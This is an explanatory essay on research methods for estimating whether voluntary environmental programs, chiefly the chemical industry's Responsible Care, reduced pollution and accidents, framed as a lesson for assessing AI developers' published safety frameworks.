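# What studies of voluntary environmental programs imply for AI safety frameworks

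## How the effect of a voluntary program is estimated

In a voluntary program, firms promise to do more than the law requires, and they may join or leave freely. Such programs spread in US environmental policy from about 1990. Trade associations run some, such as the chemical industry's Responsible Care. Governments run others, such as 33/50, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) called on firms to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. Members usually gain public recognition and face little or no penalty if they fall short. Since the 1990s, economists have tried to measure whether members pollute less than they would have if they had not joined. Their results conflict, and much of the disagreement comes from how they measured the effect.

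AI developers now make similar promises. An AI safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. The first appeared in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for such capabilities. Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish a framework, four more joined them later, and twelve had published one by December 2025. Developers also revise their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, five of them from 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published fuller versions, which sometimes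 still lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clarity about who has the authority to decide. They did so as compliance deadlines approached in the US and the EU, which raises the question of how much effect the frameworks themselves have. A developer that tests its models carefully might have done so without a framework, because customers expect it or because a law was about to require it. More basically, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve frameworks, found commitments so vague that outsiders have trouble determining whether a company has kept them.

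### The counterfactual

Suppose the member plants of a voluntary program released 1,000 tonnes of toxic chemicals in the year before it began and 500 tonnes five years later. The sponsor announces a cut of 50%. But without the program, the same plants would have cut their releases by 45%, to 550 tonnes, because newer equipment wastes less raw material and a new air-quality law required some of the reductions. The program then accounts for only 50 tonnes of the 500-tonne cut, a tenth of what the sponsor announced.

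The 550 tonnes are the counterfactual, the outcome if the participating firms had not joined. The effect of a program is the actual outcome minus the counterfactual, here a reduction of 50 tonnes, or 5 percent of the starting level. Researchers cannot observe the counterfactual, because they would have to go back in time and replay history without the policy (Bennear and Coglianese 2004, *Evaluating Environmental Policies*). They can only estimate it, and the research designs described below are different ways of doing that.

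Sponsors mostly report the change since some reference year instead of estimating the program's effect. Canada's ARET program, which began in 1994, let each participating plant choose any base year after 1987, so a plant could pick a year in which it had polluted unusually heavily. By the end of 1998, members reported discharges 67% below their base-year levels. Harrison points out in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* that the program's own figures indicate roughly half of that fall came before the program existed. A quarter of the base-year emissions were substances that Canadian law already regulated.

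Regulation can account for nearly all of a decline in pollution that looks voluntary. Canada also has a public register of toxic releases, and many commentators credited publicity for the drop in reported totals. Among plants that reported every year from 1993 to 1998, on-site releases fell by 37%. Harrison and Antweiler then excluded the pulp and paper mills, which had come under new national rules, and one Quebec factory that had faced enforcement action. Releases from the remaining plants had risen by 7%.

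Harrison also describes a harder standard: comparing a program with the regulation that a government might have adopted instead. A program can achieve more than no program would have and still do worse than the regulation it helped to prevent. Most of the studies do not attempt this comparison, so even their favorable results show only that a program was better than no program.

### Why firms join, and how that distorts comparisons

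The record of firms that did not join is the obvious estimate of how participants would have performed without the program. Whether it is a good estimate depends on why the participants joined.

One reason is that firms in an industry share a reputation. After the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, the share prices of other chemical companies fell too. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, describes this as a commons problem in which outsiders have poor information about which firms are clean, so they hold the industry responsible for its worst members, and a careful firm cannot protect its reputation by acting alone. Nash studied the codes of conduct of US trade associations and found them in industries that citizens and government regard as lacking self-control, untrustworthy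 or inherently unsafe.

Firms also have individual motives for joining. Membership can help a firm appeal to environmentally minded customers and investors. It may also hold off regulation, which seems to be a strong motive. In a European Commission survey that Harrison cites, about two thirds of industry respondents named the chance to avoid or postpone regulation as the most important benefit of voluntary agreements. Members can exchange know-how at workshops, which help most when a firm has not yet made the basic improvements. Membership can also help a firm that is sued after an accident. King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the firm can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

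When a whole industry shares the benefit of a program's reputation, firms have an incentive to free ride, which means enjoying that benefit without doing the work the program asks for. A firm can free ride from outside, by never joining, or from inside, by joining and changing nothing (economists call the inside version moral hazard). Sponsors have limited means of preventing either, because antitrust law restricts the penalties that competitors may impose on each other, and a member that dislikes a penalty can leave. One remedy is third-party certification, in which an outside auditor confirms that a firm meets the program's requirements. A program can also survive some free riding. In a theoretical model by Dawson and Segerson, a critical number of firms cut their pollution even while others free ride, because these firms would lose more if the program failed and stricter rules followed.

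The insurance motive creates a different problem, adverse selection, in which the program attracts worse performers because they gain most from its reputation. If nobody screens applicants, a dirty firm can use membership to look like a clean one.

All this makes members different from non-members before the program has had any effect. When those differences also affect the outcome, they cause selection bias, which can make the estimated effect too high or too low. In the invented program, members cut their releases by 50%, and the program caused 5 points of that cut. If the members joined because they already had cheap reductions planned, and non-members without such plans cut by only 30%, a simple comparison gives an effect of 20 points, four times the true one. If the members instead joined because they had old, dirty plants and wanted help, and non-members with modern plants cut by 55%,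 the program appears to have made pollution worse by 5 points.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger stress in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that nobody can tell in advance which of these situations holds. Analysts of the energy-conservation programs that began in the 1970s argued over the same point. Some held that volunteers are the people who can save energy most cheaply, so evaluations overstate the benefit. Keating replied that volunteers may be those with the most to gain from the program, who would have done less than their neighbors without it. Harrison thinks overstatement is the likelier error in programs that pay no subsidy, since firms that have already paid to clean up can join and get credit for it. That is a reasonable guess about programs like 33/50, but it fits less well where dirty firms join to deflect scrutiny.

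### Four research designs

Random assignment would remove the problem. If a lottery decided which plants joined, members and non-members would differ only by chance, and researchers could estimate the program's effect by comparing the two groups. But Bennear and Coglianese found such experiments rare, if not entirely nonexistent, in environmental policy, so researchers have to study firms that chose whether to join.

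**Matching** means pairing each participant with a non-participant that looks alike on measured traits, such as size, industry and age.

effect = average over all members of (member's emissions − emissions of its match)

Matching plants on one trait is easy, but with ten traits, a plant may have no counterpart that resembles it on all of them. Researchers therefore often use each plant's traits to estimate its probability of joining, called the propensity score, and pair participants with nonparticipants whose scores are close. The economist Michael Greenstone used this approach, along with regression, to study a compulsory policy. Sulfur dioxide had fallen faster in US counties that came under stricter Clean Air Act rules than in other counties. When he compared similar counties, the rules accounted for only a small decrease, which was generally not statistically significant.

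Researchers who use matching assume they have measured everything that influences both whether a plant joins and how much it pollutes. This is a strong assumption for a voluntary program, because no database records how much managers care about the environment, and those who care more are more likely both to enroll their plants and to reduce pollution even without the program.

**Difference-in-differences** means comparing the change over time among participants with the change among non-participants.

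effect = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

If committed managers had always kept their plants cleaner by the same margin, that margin appears both before and after the program began, and the subtraction removes it. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the program, which economists call parallel trends. The result can depend on whether that change is measured in tonnes or percentages. Suppose the non-members in the invented example went from 800 tonnes to 440, a cut of 45%. In percentages, the formula gives the right answer, a reduction of 5 points. In tonnes, it gives 500 minus 360, or 140 tonnes, nearly three times the true effect of 50. When two groups start at different levels and both are falling, their trends cannot be parallel in both tonnes and percentages, so the researcher has to decide which assumption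 is more believable.

This choice matters less when the comparison group starts out similar, so some studies match first and then take differences. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016) did this for Ohio's Tox-Minus Initiative. In 2007 the state invited 100 of its top emitters to set five-year reduction goals; 44 of them joined, along with 9 plants that had received no formal invitation. The study found a significant decline in air emissions among invited plants, whether or not they joined. The decline among those that did not join is a spillover, an effect of a program on non-members. If non-members cut emissions because of the program, they no longer show what would have happened without it, and the estimated effect is too low.

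**Fixed effects** extend the same idea to many plants and many years. The method removes every lasting difference between firms or plants, so that only changes within each one count. In a simple version, the emissions *y* of plant *i* in year *t* are

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + bₜ + δPᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

where aᵢ is a constant for each plant, bₜ captures whatever affected all plants in that year, Pᵢₜ equals 1 in years when the plant is in the program and 0 otherwise, and eᵢₜ is everything left over. The number of interest is δ, the average change that goes with membership. King and Lenox used yearly improvement as the outcome in place of the level of emissions, so each firm's constant absorbs its usual pace of improvement.

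The method assumes that when a plant joins, nothing else changes within it that also affects its emissions. This assumption fails if, for example, a new director enrolls the plant in the program and replaces its boilers in the same year. A plant that was a member throughout, or never, contributes almost nothing to the estimate of δ, because its constant absorbs its membership status. The estimate is therefore imprecise if few plants join or leave, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn against reading a statistically insignificant result of this kind as evidence that a program had no effect.

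**Instrumental variables** deal with differences that researchers cannot see and that change over time. An instrumental variable is a factor that shifts the chance of joining but affects the outcome in no other way. Bennear and Coglianese imagine an agency that mails invitations to a random sample of plants. With an instrument of this simple kind,

effect = (average outcome of invited plants − average outcome of the rest) ÷ (share of invited plants that joined − share of the rest that joined)

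Suppose 40% of plants invited by letter join a program, compared with 10% of the others. Invited plants cut their emissions by 47% on average, and the others by 45.5%. The letter therefore raises membership by 30 percentage points and the average cut by 1.5 points, so the estimated effect of joining is 1.5 ÷ 0.30, or 5 points. This estimate applies only to plants that would join if they received the letter but not otherwise. It doesn't measure the effect on plants that would join in any case, or never.

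A valid instrument must change who joins the program (relevance) and affect pollution only through joining (exclusion). The data can show the first but can never fully establish the second. In Ohio, invited plants reduced their emissions even when they declined to join, so a regulator's invitation can apparently act as a nudge or a threat in its own right, in which case it would fail the exclusion condition.

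Real programs seldom invite participants at random, so researchers have to look for other instruments. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the fact that a chemical company joins Responsible Care as a whole. If local pressure forces a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the company. If it then joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, though nothing has changed in Louisiana. The characteristics of a company's other plants can thus serve as an instrument for the membership of any one of them. Exclusion requires that a cleaner process developed in New Jersey does not make it much cheaper to clean up in Louisiana. That assumption is open to doubt, and the two economists tested it statistically. Griffiths and colleagues judged valid instruments so hard to find that they did not attempt the method in Ohio.

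### The Toxics Release Inventory

Each of these designs needs yearly data on individual plants, both members and non-members, from before and after the program began. Such data exist for toxic chemicals in the United States because the law requires plants to report their yearly releases of listed chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public register with data from 1987 onward.

According to EPA's *Factors to Consider When Using Toxics Release Inventory Data* (2025), a plant must report if it is in a covered industry, has the equivalent of ten or more full-time employees, and in a year makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or uses more than 10,000 pounds of it in some other way. Some chemicals have much lower thresholds, down to 0.1 gram for dioxins. The list has more than 800 chemicals and chemical categories. A plant must file a form for each one that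 exceeds its threshold, but the law does not require it to release less. More than 21,000 facilities reported for 2023, according to EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI National Analysis*. Together they managed 34.6 billion pounds of chemical waste and released or disposed of about a tenth of it.

Pounds are a poor measure of harm, since the list runs from food coloring to phosgene, a war gas. Researchers therefore multiply the pounds of each chemical by a toxicity weight and add up the products:

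E = Σ (weight of chemical × pounds released)

King and Lenox took their weights from the rules on accidental spills. A company must report a spill of one pound of arsenic but only a spill of 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. The EPA has since built a finer scale, described in its *RSEI Toxicity Weights*. Its weights run from 0.02 to 1.4 billion and reflect only the effects of long-term exposure on human health, leaving out short-term poisoning and damage to wildlife. The spill-based scale spans a factor of 5,000 and the newer one a factor of 70 billion, so a plant's ranking can depend heavily on which one a study uses. Weighting can even reverse a result. In the Canadian register, total on-site releases fell by 30% between 1993 and 1998 but rose by 9% when weighted for toxicity.

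Plants prepare their own reports. Where they have no measurements, they may submit reasonable estimates, which a senior manager must certify. The EPA checks the data and can fine plants that break the rules, but Harrison describes the oversight as minimal. Reported releases may fall because a plant has changed its estimation method or moved waste into a category it doesn't have to report. A plant that falls below a chemical's reporting threshold disappears from the data for that chemical while still releasing some of it. The register also lacks output figures, so a plant that halves its production appears to have cut its pollution. It does include the ratio of each year's production to the previous year's, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that a plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

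Some of these errors matter less when judging a voluntary program, because comparing members with non-members largely cancels errors that both groups make in the same way. Errors are a more serious problem when joining changes how a plant makes its estimates, for example because the program teaches its staff to measure better or gives them a reason to choose flattering estimates.

Voluntary reporting provides worse data for these estimates. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) relied on the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) because Kim and Lyon had found a strategic bias in the greenhouse gas reductions that companies chose to disclose to the US government. Often there is no data to analyze. Of 137 voluntary agreements that the European Commission examined in 1997, 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results, and 47 required no monitoring. The EPA later ran its Performance Track program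 without collecting data on how non-members' emissions were changing. Coglianese writes in *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* that the agency could therefore never demonstrate any improvement that the companies would not have made anyway.

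## Responsible Care and factory pollution, 1989 to 2001

Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, put the US chemical industry's toxic releases at 1.59 billion pounds a year, which was 44% of the national total and three times the figure for metals, the next largest source. Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary program, therefore covered a large share of the pollution in the Toxics Release Inventory, and economists could compare its members with other chemical companies plant by plant.

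Responsible Care followed a long decline in public trust in the chemical industry. King and Lenox report that between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, while the share with an unfavorable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. The Bhopal disaster did the most damage. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies. Canadian chemical producers started the program in the mid-1980s, and the US Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in October 1989.

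The association required its members, about 180 firms that produced most of the industry's output, to adopt Responsible Care, so a company that wanted the association's lobbying had to accept the program too. Many firms in the program had joined the association years earlier and stayed when the terms changed, so they had never weighed the program on its own merits.

### What members promised, and who checked

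Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 practices in total. The codes covered pollution, process safety, employee health, distribution, handling of products after sale, and relations with neighbors. The pollution prevention code, printed in the Chemical Manufacturers' Association's *Responsible Care*, had 14 practices. Members had to keep a yearly inventory of the wastes and releases at each plant, assess their possible effects on health and the environment, discuss them with employees and the public, and set goals and plans for reducing them.

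The code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no target level or deadline. Companies were to strive for annual reductions, though the code allowed for increases caused by higher production or new operations. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Each year, members reported how far they had implemented each practice, on a self-assessment that the chief executive signed. The association did not require anyone outside the company to check it. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, describes how the association tightened this system over the following decade:

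- At first there was no deadline, and only a consultant who tabulated the results knew how individual companies were doing.
- In 1994 the association introduced an optional review by a team of industry managers and outsiders. The team checked that a company had, for example, a documented plan for transport accidents, but did not evaluate whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who saw it. About half the members had gone through a review by July 2000.
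- In 1996 the board set the end of 1999 as the deadline for implementing every practice. It also began to give the names of lagging firms to one of its committees, which urged them to do more.
- From 1998 each firm had to set at least one performance goal and publish its progress.
- In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on some aspects of their performance and send the ranking to the membership.

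The association says it never expelled any member, though some firms reportedly resigned under pressure. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

The program's motto was "Don't trust us, track us", but members gave outsiders little information to track them with. In 1992 Robert Kennedy, the chief executive of Union Carbide, called the industry's voluntary reports a random walk, because companies used different formats, time frames and definitions. He wanted independent verification of every plant, modeled on financial audits. Cunningham thought the program would almost certainly fail without outside oversight. He expected the large multinationals to make an effort, since a disaster would hurt them most, but he expected the small firms with old plants and thin profits to free ride.

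Nash summarizes interviews from the mid-1990s with 16 mid-sized members, which suggest that the rules changed some practices much more than others. Some members said the program had led them to do little more than document what they already did. Others used it mainly to promote their reputation, and a few put significant resources into it. Responses varied most inside the plant, where the pollution comes from, but all 16 had begun to audit the safety of the carriers that moved their chemicals, and almost all had involved employees more in community relations.

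### Dirtier firms were members

Between 1987 and 1996 the chemical industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half. Its trade association, the American Chemistry Council, still reports its results as declines over time. The council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists a 6% reduction in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017 but gives no figure for other companies.

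King and Lenox asked instead whether members had cut their releases faster than non-members. They linked the inventory to a commercial database of employers and matched 3,606 of 4,221 chemical plants, which belonged to about 1,500 firms. In their data, 130 firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were mostly large companies and owned about a third of the plants.

Raw totals would be misleading, because a large plant releases more than a small one and a maker of cellulose fibers more than a maker of industrial gases. For each narrow sub-industry *j* and each year *t*, King and Lenox therefore estimated how releases depend on size:

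predicted Eᵢₜ = αⱼₜ + β₁ⱼₜsᵢₜ + β₂ⱼₜsᵢₜ²

Here sᵢₜ is the size of plant *i*, measured by number of employees. A plant's relative emissions are its actual releases minus its predicted releases, divided by the typical spread of such differences. Suppose the formula predicts 100 units for plants of a certain size, and the typical spread is 50 units. A plant of that size scores +0.6 if it releases 130 units and −0.4 if it releases 80. If one firm owns both plants, and three quarters of its production is at the dirtier one, the firm scores 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.35.

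On this measure, members in 1990 were dirtier than other firms of similar size. They also operated in dirtier sub-industries, concentrated more on chemicals and had better-known names. King and Lenox measured how well known a firm was by asking business students which companies or brands they recognized. Size mattered more for membership than dirtiness. By King and Lenox's coefficients, a firm with the sample's average traits, including about 140 employees, had roughly a 3% chance of being a member. That chance rose to about 5% if its score was one point dirtier, or to about 14% if it instead had 3,000 employees.

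King and Lenox attribute the pattern to adverse selection. This is doubtful for the 1990 members, because most of them belonged to the association before it had a program. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data, the owners of 89% of member plants had belonged in 1988 and 1989, compared with 5% for other plants. The firms that joined between 1991 and 1996, after the program began, are better evidence. They too were dirtier than those that stayed out, though the difference was smaller (a coefficient of 0.128, against 0.237 for membership in 1990). The firms that left were also dirtier than non-members, so there is no sign that the program was driving clean companies out.

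### Slower improvement among members

King and Lenox also tested whether members, even if dirtier, improved faster than non-members. They used the yearly improvement in each firm's relative emissions between 1990 and 1996. Without fixed effects, members' scores improved by 0.045 less per year than those of comparable non-members, with a standard error of 0.014. The difference is statistically significant but small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of yearly changes.

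The result depends heavily on whether the comparison accounts for how dirty firms were at the start. In the raw data, membership and relative improvement are almost uncorrelated (−0.004). But dirty firms usually improve faster than clean ones, because they still have cheap reductions available and because a bad year may be due to an accident that does not recur. Members started out dirtier, so the regression predicts faster improvement for them, and much of the −0.045 comes from their failure to achieve it.

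With fixed effects, the coefficient showed a larger shortfall, −0.070, but the standard error almost tripled to 0.040 and the result was no longer significant. The 95% interval runs from about −0.15 to +0.01. Only firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996 contribute to this estimate, and membership grew by just 30 firms in a sample of about 1,500, so the result lost significance mostly because little information was left. For individual plants, however, the coefficient shrank, from a significant −0.021 to an insignificant −0.009. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the program did harm, but more confident that it had not helped.

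Their other test compares the years before and after the program began. Association membership is known for the late 1980s too, so long-standing members also contribute to the fixed-effects estimate here. The outcome is the yearly fall in a firm's total weighted releases:

improvement = (Eₜ − Eₜ₊₁) ÷ ½(Eₜ + Eₜ₊₁)

After 1990, other firms' yearly improvement rose by 0.108, or about 11 percentage points. The coefficient for the additional change among members was −0.091, so their improvement rose by only 0.108 − 0.091 = 0.017. The −0.091 is a difference-in-differences estimate. King and Lenox calculated it in four ways, and it was significant each time:

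| Level and method | Change in others' yearly improvement after 1990 | Additional change for members | Total change for members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms, without fixed effects | 0.108 | −0.091 | 0.017 |
| Firms, with fixed effects | 0.119 | −0.108 | 0.011 |
| Plants, without fixed effects | 0.131 | −0.074 | 0.057 |
| Plants, with fixed effects | 0.193 | −0.086 | 0.107 |

King and Lenox concluded that members were improving no faster than before. That holds in the firm-level rows, but in the plant-level rows members did improve faster than before, although their pace increased less than nonmembers' did. A company with fifty plants counts once in the firm-level rows and fifty times in the plant-level rows. The difference could mean that members with many plants did better than members with few, which would fit Cunningham's expectation about large companies.

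The two groups improved at about the same pace before 1990, which supports the comparison. However, the data from before the program cover only 1987 to 1989, which is too short a period to show whether the trends were parallel.

### Did the program change non-members?

The most surprising result in the table is that firms outside Responsible Care improved the most after 1990 (0.108). King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing activists' and neighbors' attention to companies that had not joined.

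If Responsible Care also affected non-members, their improvement does not show how members would have improved without the program. Suppose the program had raised the yearly improvement of non-members by 12 points and that of members by 3. It would have reduced pollution in both groups, but a difference-in-differences estimate of its effect would be −9 points, close to the one King and Lenox obtained.

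Little evidence supports this explanation. Barnett and King studied how an accident at one chemical company harms others. They found that this harm increased after a major industry crisis and decreased after the program began, and that the program seems to have reduced the harm that members' accidents did to the rest of the industry. This suggests that the program partly protected companies outside it, which is hard to reconcile with those companies facing greater pressure. Still, these companies could have suffered less from others' accidents while attracting more criticism for their own routine emissions.

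Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the EPA started its 33/50 program in 1991. A comparison of two periods cannot separate the effects of these changes from those of Responsible Care, and the changes would distort the estimate if they affected non-members more than members.

King and Lenox attribute the members' poor record to the lack of sanctions. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox similarly questioned such programs because membership cost little and nobody enforced the rules. Their explanation is plausible, but a study of one program without sanctions cannot show what sanctions would have achieved. King and Lenox support it by comparing Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an association of US reactor operators that another researcher credited with making reactors safer. The institute twice gave the government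 regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. But the institute also had fewer members than Responsible Care, and they faced less competition, so its success may not have been due to enforcement alone.

According to King's later account, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), the industry at first resisted the findings, then changed the program's leadership and introduced outside verification.

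### Estimates with instrumental variables

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger reexamined the question with data from 1988 to 2001. They used two sets of instrumental variables instead of fixed effects.

One set consists of traits of a company's other plants, including how much of their pollution falls under strict federal technology standards, how dirty their sub-industries are, and the income, schooling and air quality of the surrounding areas. Because single-plant firms have no other plants, the full-sample analysis uses institutional facts instead, chiefly whether the owner belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed and how common the program was among other plants in the same sub-industry.

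The 2013 version of the study covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms. It found that Responsible Care membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% and its pollution per employee by 15.1%. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by 4% a year, so the 15.9% increase offset about four years of decline.

An earlier draft had a milder conclusion. It covered the same years but only 2,735 plants and 1,523 firms, and its main outcome was air pollution per employee. The estimated effect in the full sample was a 5% increase, which was not statistically significant (95% interval −2% to +12%). The published estimate lies outside that interval.

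An extra 543 plants and a different measure of pollution could explain part of the gap between the draft's estimate and the published one, and the choice of model probably matters too. The draft's main model includes each plant's pollution in the previous year, with a coefficient of about 0.9, so its 5% is the effect within a single year. An effect of that size, repeated every year, would build up toward 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or about 50%. When the two economists dropped the previous year's pollution and gave each plant its own constant instead, the estimate more than doubled to 11%, which is much closer to the published figure but still not statistically significant.

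By the same arithmetic, the draft's most favorable estimate, a 2% reduction, is small for one year but would build up to nearly 20% over a long membership. The draft calls the estimate small, but its results do not rule out a worthwhile benefit as firmly as that suggests.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no significant average reduction in pollution in any of the draft's many variants. They tried different periods, different sets of instruments, releases to water and land, and a sample limited to plants whose owners changed status. In some variants, members increased their air pollution per employee by 7 to 9%, but these results were significant only at the looser 10% level. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut toxic releases is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased them, and 15.9% is better read as one estimate from a wide range than as the size of the effect.

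The draft also reports a simple regression, with controls but no instruments, in which members' pollution per employee was about 24% above that of other plants. With instruments, the gap fell to 5%. Most of the apparent harm was therefore due to selection, that is, to the kind of firm that belonged to the program.

Some plants might have benefited despite the average result. The draft found that the effect was less harmful at plants that had been dirtier the year before, where advice from other companies should help most. But it found a significant reduction in pollution at only about 1% of member plants. Plant size and firm size made no significant difference, so these results do not support the idea that large companies made the effort while small ones shirked.

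Gamper-Rabindran and Finger offer two explanations for how pollution could increase after a program to cut it. Regulators may scrutinize members less, or companies may treat joining as a substitute for reducing pollution. They did not design the study to test which explanation is right.

### How far to trust the estimates

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's instruments easily passed the tests of relevance in the draft. The standard statistic was 2,025 for the full sample, and a value above 11 is enough to keep the bias small. But much of this strength came from one further instrument, whether the owner had been a member in the previous year. Without it, the statistic fell to 62 in the full sample, and from 726 to 21 in the sample of firms with several plants, just above the required 19. When last year's membership was included, most of the traits of a firm's other plants hardly helped to predict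 membership.

That is a problem because past membership is the instrument least likely to affect pollution only through participation in the program. Association members were dirtier than other firms when the program began, and the causes, such as old equipment or a reluctance to spend on abatement, probably persisted. The draft controls for size, sub-industry and the previous year's pollution, but its estimate is reliable only if those controls account for the lasting differences between members and other firms.

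The traits of a company's other plants are more convincing, but they could also affect pollution directly. A company under pressure in New Jersey might move dirty production to Louisiana. The pressure would then raise both the company's chance of joining the program and its pollution in Louisiana, making the program appear to increase pollution.

The draft also reports a test of exclusion, which checks whether different instruments produce compatible estimates. The estimates were compatible, but the test cannot detect a bias that all the instruments share.

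Neither study had production figures, so both used employee numbers to adjust for plant size. King and Lenox had employee counts only for 1996 and worked backward to estimate earlier years, partly using the production ratios that plants report to the inventory. Errors in those ratios may have made a real effect harder to detect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead compiled employee numbers for each plant.

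Members' pollution per employee would also rise if they automated faster than other companies, even if each tonne of product became no dirtier. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore also looked at total pollution, and in the published version it rose by almost the same percentage as pollution per employee. Job cuts at member plants cannot explain that result, but higher output from the same workforce could, because it would raise both measures.

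King and Lenox raise the possibility that members looked dirtier because they reported more cautiously or more accurately. There is reason to take this seriously, because the pollution prevention code required every member plant to inventory its releases and update the inventory each year, and a company that looks harder for releases will find more of them.

If members' excess pollution was partly an artifact of reporting, they had less real catching up to do, and the −0.045 exaggerates their failure. Fixed effects remove the influence of reporting habits that never changed, but not of habits that began with the program. The draft's estimates by period offer a rough check, because a one-time improvement in reporting should raise measured pollution in the early years, and the effect should then fade. The estimated effect was +9% in 1990–1992, +5% in 1993–1995, +2% in 1996–1998 and +9% again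 in 1999–2001. The rebound does not fit the reporting explanation, but the standard errors are 4 to 5 points, so these differences could easily be chance.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger accept that their estimates would be too pessimistic about the program if it also led non-members to pollute less. They reply that members, who shared their best practices, should have gained more from any new technology. That reply addresses the spread of know-how, but not King and Lenox's suggestion that non-members improved because they came under more pressure than members did.

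All these results concern toxic releases, the subject of one of the six codes. Members may have done better on the others, and the interviews suggest that they did in distribution and community relations. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger add that plant managers may have put process safety first because an accident had prompted the program. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined that possibility separately.

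## Responsible Care and industrial accidents

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, who found no reduction in pollution from Responsible Care, also studied its effect on serious accidents and found a large benefit. Their database covers 1,867 firms and 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001, the same years as their pollution study. By their main estimate, membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of the study, describes it as the first test of that question. A national commission had already recommended, after the BP oil spill of 2010, that the drilling industry regulate itself on the model of Responsible Care.

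### What counted as an accident

The accident records come from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency for workplace safety. Employers had to report any work accident that killed an employee or put at least three in the hospital. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted 304 such accidents, 110 of them fatal, in 23,780 plant-years (one plant observed for one year), or about one accident every 78 plant-years.

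They also analyzed 212 code-related accidents. An accident counted as code-related if OSHA cited the plant for breaking a standard related to one of the program's codes, or if it involved a chemical leak, high pressure, a fire or an explosion. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, used the same categories for later years, and their list of relevant standards includes those on walking surfaces and protective equipment. A fatal fall could therefore count as code-related, although the program began as a response to a toxic gas leak.

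Finger and Gamper-Rabindran linked accidents to plants by comparing the names and addresses in OSHA's records with those in the Toxics Release Inventory, which is an error-prone method. Li and colleagues, who linked the same two sources, found many small differences in street addresses, checked the plants on Google Maps and dropped those they could not confirm. When researchers miss a link, the accident is missing from the data and the plant looks safe. If the plants of large, well-known companies are easier to identify, missed links would make members look more dangerous than they were.

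Member plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 for other plants. But member plants tended to be larger, so more people were at risk in each. The American Chemistry Council instead counts injuries per employee, and it reports that members' safety record in 2024 was almost three times better than that of the chemical industry overall. Neither comparison shows how safe member plants would have been outside the program. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran therefore controlled for the number of employees, union status, past inspections and fines, the neighborhood, and the plant's pollution, which they used as a rough measure of how hazardous it was.

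### An instrument from air-pollution law

Those controls cannot account for unmeasured hazards, so the two economists also needed an instrument. They used the share of a firm's reported toxic releases that consists of hazardous air pollutants, a group of 188 chemicals. The Clean Air Act requires plants to limit these pollutants with the technology that the best-controlled plants of the same type already use. A firm with a high share has to clean up whether or not it joins Responsible Care, so following the program's pollution code costs it little extra, and joining brings good publicity. Firms with a higher share were more likely to be members (coefficient 0.342, standard error 0.052).

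In their pollution study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could use such a measure only for a company's other plants. When they studied accidents, they could use the share for the whole firm, as long as air-pollution rules do not affect safety.

They argue that controlling pollution and preventing accidents call for different measures. A plant controls air pollutants by burning or absorbing gases before they escape, and prevents accidents by installing guards and watching for a build-up of pressure. Separate agencies write the rules for each and coordinate little. Cleaner air inside a plant might still protect workers' health, but the diseases it prevents take years to develop and would not be recorded as accidents.

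This case is reasonable but leaves some gaps. Some of these pollutants are dangerous to handle, so firms with a high share of them may have more accidents, which would make the program look less effective than it was. A firm that rebuilds a production line to meet the air rules may also replace worn-out equipment, which would make the program look more effective than it was.

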